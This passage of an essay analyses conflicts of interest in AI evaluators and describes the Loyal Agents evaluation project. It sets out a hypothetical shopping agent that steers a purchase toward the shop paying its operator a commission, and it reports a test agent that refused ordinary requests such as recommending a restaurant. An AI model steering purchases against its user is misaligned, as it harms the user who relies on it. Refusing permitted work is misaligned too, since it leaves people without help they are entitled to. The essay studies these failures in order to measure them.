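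The operator of an AI evaluator may have fees to protect and clients to lose, even though the model itself has neither. The operator also chooses the prompt, the rubric, the judge and which results to publish, which leaves plenty of room for bias. In TraderBench, for example, changing the judge moved one agent's overall score by as much as 11 points. An operator could try several judges and publish the highest score without falsifying anything, whereas Gujarat's auditors had to invent readings. Operators should therefore commit to a judge and rubric before they see any scores.

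Random assignment and repeat checks would both carry over well to AI evaluators. Random assignment stops vendors from shopping for a lenient evaluator. To see how repeat checks would help, suppose an evaluator tests a service on 50 tasks and wrongly passes five of them. If someone else marks a random ten of the tasks again, the same 20% share as in Gujarat, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the five is among them. Across three such services, the chance of finding at least one false pass rises to 97%.

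But a repeat check only helps if the second evaluator is better than the first, or at least makes different mistakes, so running the same judge again isn't enough. No instrument can measure the quality of a marketing plan the way a second laboratory can measure emissions from the same chimney. An honest evaluator might fail a repeat check because the checker applies different standards, and a bonus for matching the checker would then reward evaluators for imitating it. The Gujarat scheme is therefore a better model for testing how AI services handle refunds and bookings than for testing how well they write essays.

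The cluster of readings just under the limit suggests another check on AI evaluators. If a rating scheme has a pass mark of 80 and far more services score 81 than 79, someone should look at how the evaluator marked them. The pattern isn't proof of cheating, since vendors may improve their products until they pass and then stop. Duflo and colleagues needed the repeat readings to rule out the same innocent explanation for the cluster they found.

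Unlike a rating site, Gujarat's regulator could also make plants accept an assigned auditor, and it could have a plant's electricity cut off. An AI vendor can refuse to take part, and it has little reason to improve unless customers act on the ratings.

Vendors can also withhold access. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators of leading AI companies depend on those companies for access to their systems, so an auditor with a guaranteed fee may still worry about being shut out next time. They want the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company. Other fields often consider an audit firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A rater with ten vendors paying equal fees would reach the lower threshold with every one of them.

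### A purchase that succeeds but favours the vendor

Agents can have the same conflict of interest as their raters. Suppose someone asks a shopping agent for a particular camera under $500. The agent finds it for $450 at one shop and $425 at another, and buys the $450 one because that shop pays the agent's operator a commission. A deterministic check would pass the agent, because the right camera arrived and was within budget. The customer is probably happy too, and never learns that the same camera was available for $25 less.

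The price difference alone doesn't prove that the agent was disloyal, because the cheaper shop might have slow delivery or a bad returns policy. To judge the choice, a rater needs to know what options the agent saw and who was paying its operator. That information is hard to get, and *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) notes that there is no standard way to disclose such conflicts of interest. Amazon doesn't tell users of its Alexa for Shopping agent how it weighs their interests against its own profit margins and advertising relationships. Those margins and relationships give Amazon an incentive to steer customers, but they don't show that it does.

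In a simulated shop, a tester can control the commission and repeat the same request many times:

steering = P(agent picks the shop when it pays commission) − P(agent picks the shop when it doesn't)

If the agent picks the shop 62% of the time with a commission and 50% without, the steering effect is 12 percentage points. With 100 runs of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 400 of each, the margin is about 7 points. A tester can confirm that a purchase went through by checking the order record once, but needs hundreds of runs to establish a steering effect this size. On a live product, the tester usually can't switch the commission on and off to make this comparison.

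### What Loyal Agents has built so far

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests consumer products, is working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on a project to make AI agents act in the consumer's interest and to rate how well they do it. The lab describes the project on its *Loyal Agents* page.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) presents the project's main published test. The law hasn't settled whether an AI agent owes its user loyalty, and in April 2026 none of the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok included such a duty. Greenwood therefore writes the duties into a sample contract and tests whether an agent follows it. A second file lists what the user has authorised, such as purchases up to $200 from approved vendors. Rule-based checks look for specific behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before buying, and an AI judge compares each answer with a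 description of what a loyal agent would do.

The test agent was GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and the judge was GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family. The agent passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios.

These numbers are very little evidence of loyalty. The conflict-of-interest check applied to only two of the 40 consumer scenarios. The agent passed both, but an agent that was disloyal half the time would pass both one time in four. One of the passes was also weak. When the agent recommended televisions, the judge gave it only 0.50 out of 1 because it never clearly disclosed any affiliate relationships.

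All seven failures were refusals. Asked to recommend a restaurant, the agent replied that it could deal only with approved vendors like Apple and Amazon. Greenwood reasonably counts this as a failure, since an agent that won't do anything is no use to its owner. A more debatable failure was the agent's refusal to produce a credit report on a man named John Doe, where the expected answer was to produce one with care. The judge's own explanation, in the results published by the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, describes the refusal as consistent with privacy and legal standards.

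The scoring code has had problems as well. In one scenario, a loyal agent should have disclosed a 5% referral commission on a project management tool. The December 2025 version found no sign of a commission in its data and passed the agent on that check. The April version marks the check "not applicable", which is more accurate but still leaves the conflict of interest untested. The confirmation check has a similar flaw, because its 40 passes out of 40 include refusals where there was no purchase to confirm.

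Much of the wider project is still a plan, including most of what Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* page sets out:

| Part of the project | Status |
|---|---|
| Sample contract, 47 scenarios, scoring code and AI judge | Published |
| Handbook on duties of care and loyalty | In a public working repository; source of 21 scenarios |
| Test of a real shopping agent | Not in the published results |
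| Simulated settings to test the judge itself | Planned |
| Open, neutral rating service | Planned |
| Consumer trustmark | Mock-up only |

The partners also have to decide what loyalty means. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop where participants disagreed about whether an agent must only avoid harming its user or also actively advance the user's interests. The $450 camera might meet the first standard but would fail the second. Participants also considered who should certify agents, and the options included Consumer Reports itself and a new professional association.

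Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists three companies that sell AI, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, among the participants in a later workshop. Their engineers know how agents work, and a standard that no company accepts wouldn't achieve much. But the companies would also be helping to write the test that their own products have to pass.

### Whom each funder gives the rater reason to please

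The Lab's description of the planned rating service doesn't name a funder. Every possible source of money gives the rater someone to please:

| Who pays | Whom the rater has reason to please | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rated vendors | Vendors that might pay again | Lenient scores |
| Buyers | The largest subscribers | Tests that suit big customers, or praise for products they already own |
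| A platform | The platform's sales and advertising teams | High scores for its own products and those that earn it the most |
| A public body | The officials and politicians who set the budget | Reluctance to criticise favoured companies |

Buyers probably have the strongest interest in accurate ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

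A rater that charges buyers can lose money because ratings are easy to copy. Suppose a set of ratings costs $50,000 to produce and 1,000 buyers would each pay $100 for it. The set is worth producing, since buyers value it at $100,000 in total. But if 600 of them wait for someone to share it, the rater collects only $40,000 and loses $10,000. A paywall helps the rater but excludes people who can't afford the ratings.

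Platforms could pay for testing out of their commissions, but of all the funders they have the most direct interest in which product wins. Public money avoids that problem but doesn't guarantee good inspections. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing.

In the closest equivalent to the Gujarat scheme, every vendor would pay a flat fee into a fund run by an outside board, which would assign the evaluators and pay for repeat checks. Vendors would still provide the money, but none could reward a particular evaluator for a good score. Getting vendors to join would be difficult. A large marketplace could make it a condition of listing, provided the board was independent of the marketplace too.
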